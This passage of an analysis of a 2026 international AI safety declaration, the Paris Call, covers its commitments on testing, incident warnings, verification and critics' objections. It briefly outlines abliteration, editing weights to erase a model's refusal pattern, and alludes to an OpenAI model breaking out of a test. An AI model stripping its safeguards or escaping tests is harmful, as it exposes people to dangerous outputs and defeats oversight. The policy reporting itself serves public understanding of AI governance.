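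The developers acknowledge a related problem called abliteration, which removes the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Someone compares the model's internal activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it answers them, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to erase it. The model then answers dangerous questions it would previously have refused. The signatories agree that this risk needs attention and want to keep the benefits of open models, but they propose no remedy.

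#### Warnings

The third commitment, on sharing information and early warnings, is the closest to what Carney suggested in Shenzhen nine days later. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of reporting serious ones quickly. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

If an OpenAI model broke out of a test again, the declaration would not require the company to tell Ottawa or Paris by any deadline. The governments' one firmer promise is to give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Employees would often know about a dangerous incident well before regulators did.

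### What is binding, and who would check

The Paris Call is not legally binding, and the Dutch government files it as a diplomatic statement. It sets no deadlines or penalties, so a company that ignored it might lose some trust but would not be fined. It also does not set up an organisation to collect reports from the signatories or judge whether they have kept their commitments.

Some of the promises are nevertheless specific enough for outsiders to check.

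| Promise | Who makes it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format | All signatories | Whether the results appear and are comparable |
| Create a public repository | All signatories | Whether it exists and who contributes |
| Comply with recognised safety standards | All signatories | Compliance, but only where such standards exist |
| Disclose capabilities and known risks | Developers | Whether a disclosure exists, but not whether it is complete |
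| Be able to shut models down | Developers | Very little without access to the company's systems |
| Offer channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Whether a channel exists and how the law protects its users |

The repository is the best early test. It needs no new law, carries little commercial risk because it leaves out sensitive findings, and would be visible to everyone. If the signatories haven't built one within a year, they probably won't have done the harder things either.

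The published texts also differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version leaves out "verification". The Canadian page seems to have gone up about an hour before the French one, so it may be a slightly earlier draft. The word appears only in the introduction, but its omission is unfortunate because verification is the main obstacle to any agreement that includes the United States and China.

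### Supporters and critics

Macron said on X that the meeting had secured commitments "from everyone" on independent and public evaluation, alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. That overstates the result, because the US government signed nothing, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, was more critical and said the declaration had little force. Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The signatories agree to measure how dangerous a model is, but they do not agree on how dangerous it must be before a company has to stop developing it. Without a shared limit, developers could remain free to publish a worrying result and release the model anyway.

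The criticism is stronger because companies had promised more before. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. Each company set its own limits, so Seoul did not produce a common standard either. But the Paris Call contains neither promise, and it includes fewer of the leading developers.

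It does cite the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, along with the G7's Hiroshima process, the AI meeting at Évian, the Security Council meeting and the September statement at the UN. So the companies that signed in Seoul have not withdrawn those promises by signing a vaguer text. It does not list the meeting on Saint-Pierre or Carney's call among its predecessors.

Other safety organisations supported the declaration. Bengio signed for LawZero, and Henry Papadatos signed for SaferAI, a French group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Nicolas Miailhe, who had complained in May that countries had no system for sharing information about AI incidents, signed for AI Safety Connect. They can reasonably argue that shared tests have to come before shared limits, because governments can't enforce a limit they don't know how to measure. CeSIA's objection would still stand if governments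 agreed on tests but never on limits.

### After Paris

After the Paris meeting, the British government still wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). A reporting format that the Paris signatories had tested would be easier to propose there than a new one, though Washington and Beijing would have had no part in writing it.

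Carney kept making the case, raising AI with Xi on 17 November and warning about the lack of global governance the next day. France turned to its own supply of AI, and on 2 December the French presidency announced a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The same day it published another "Paris call", this one for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness.
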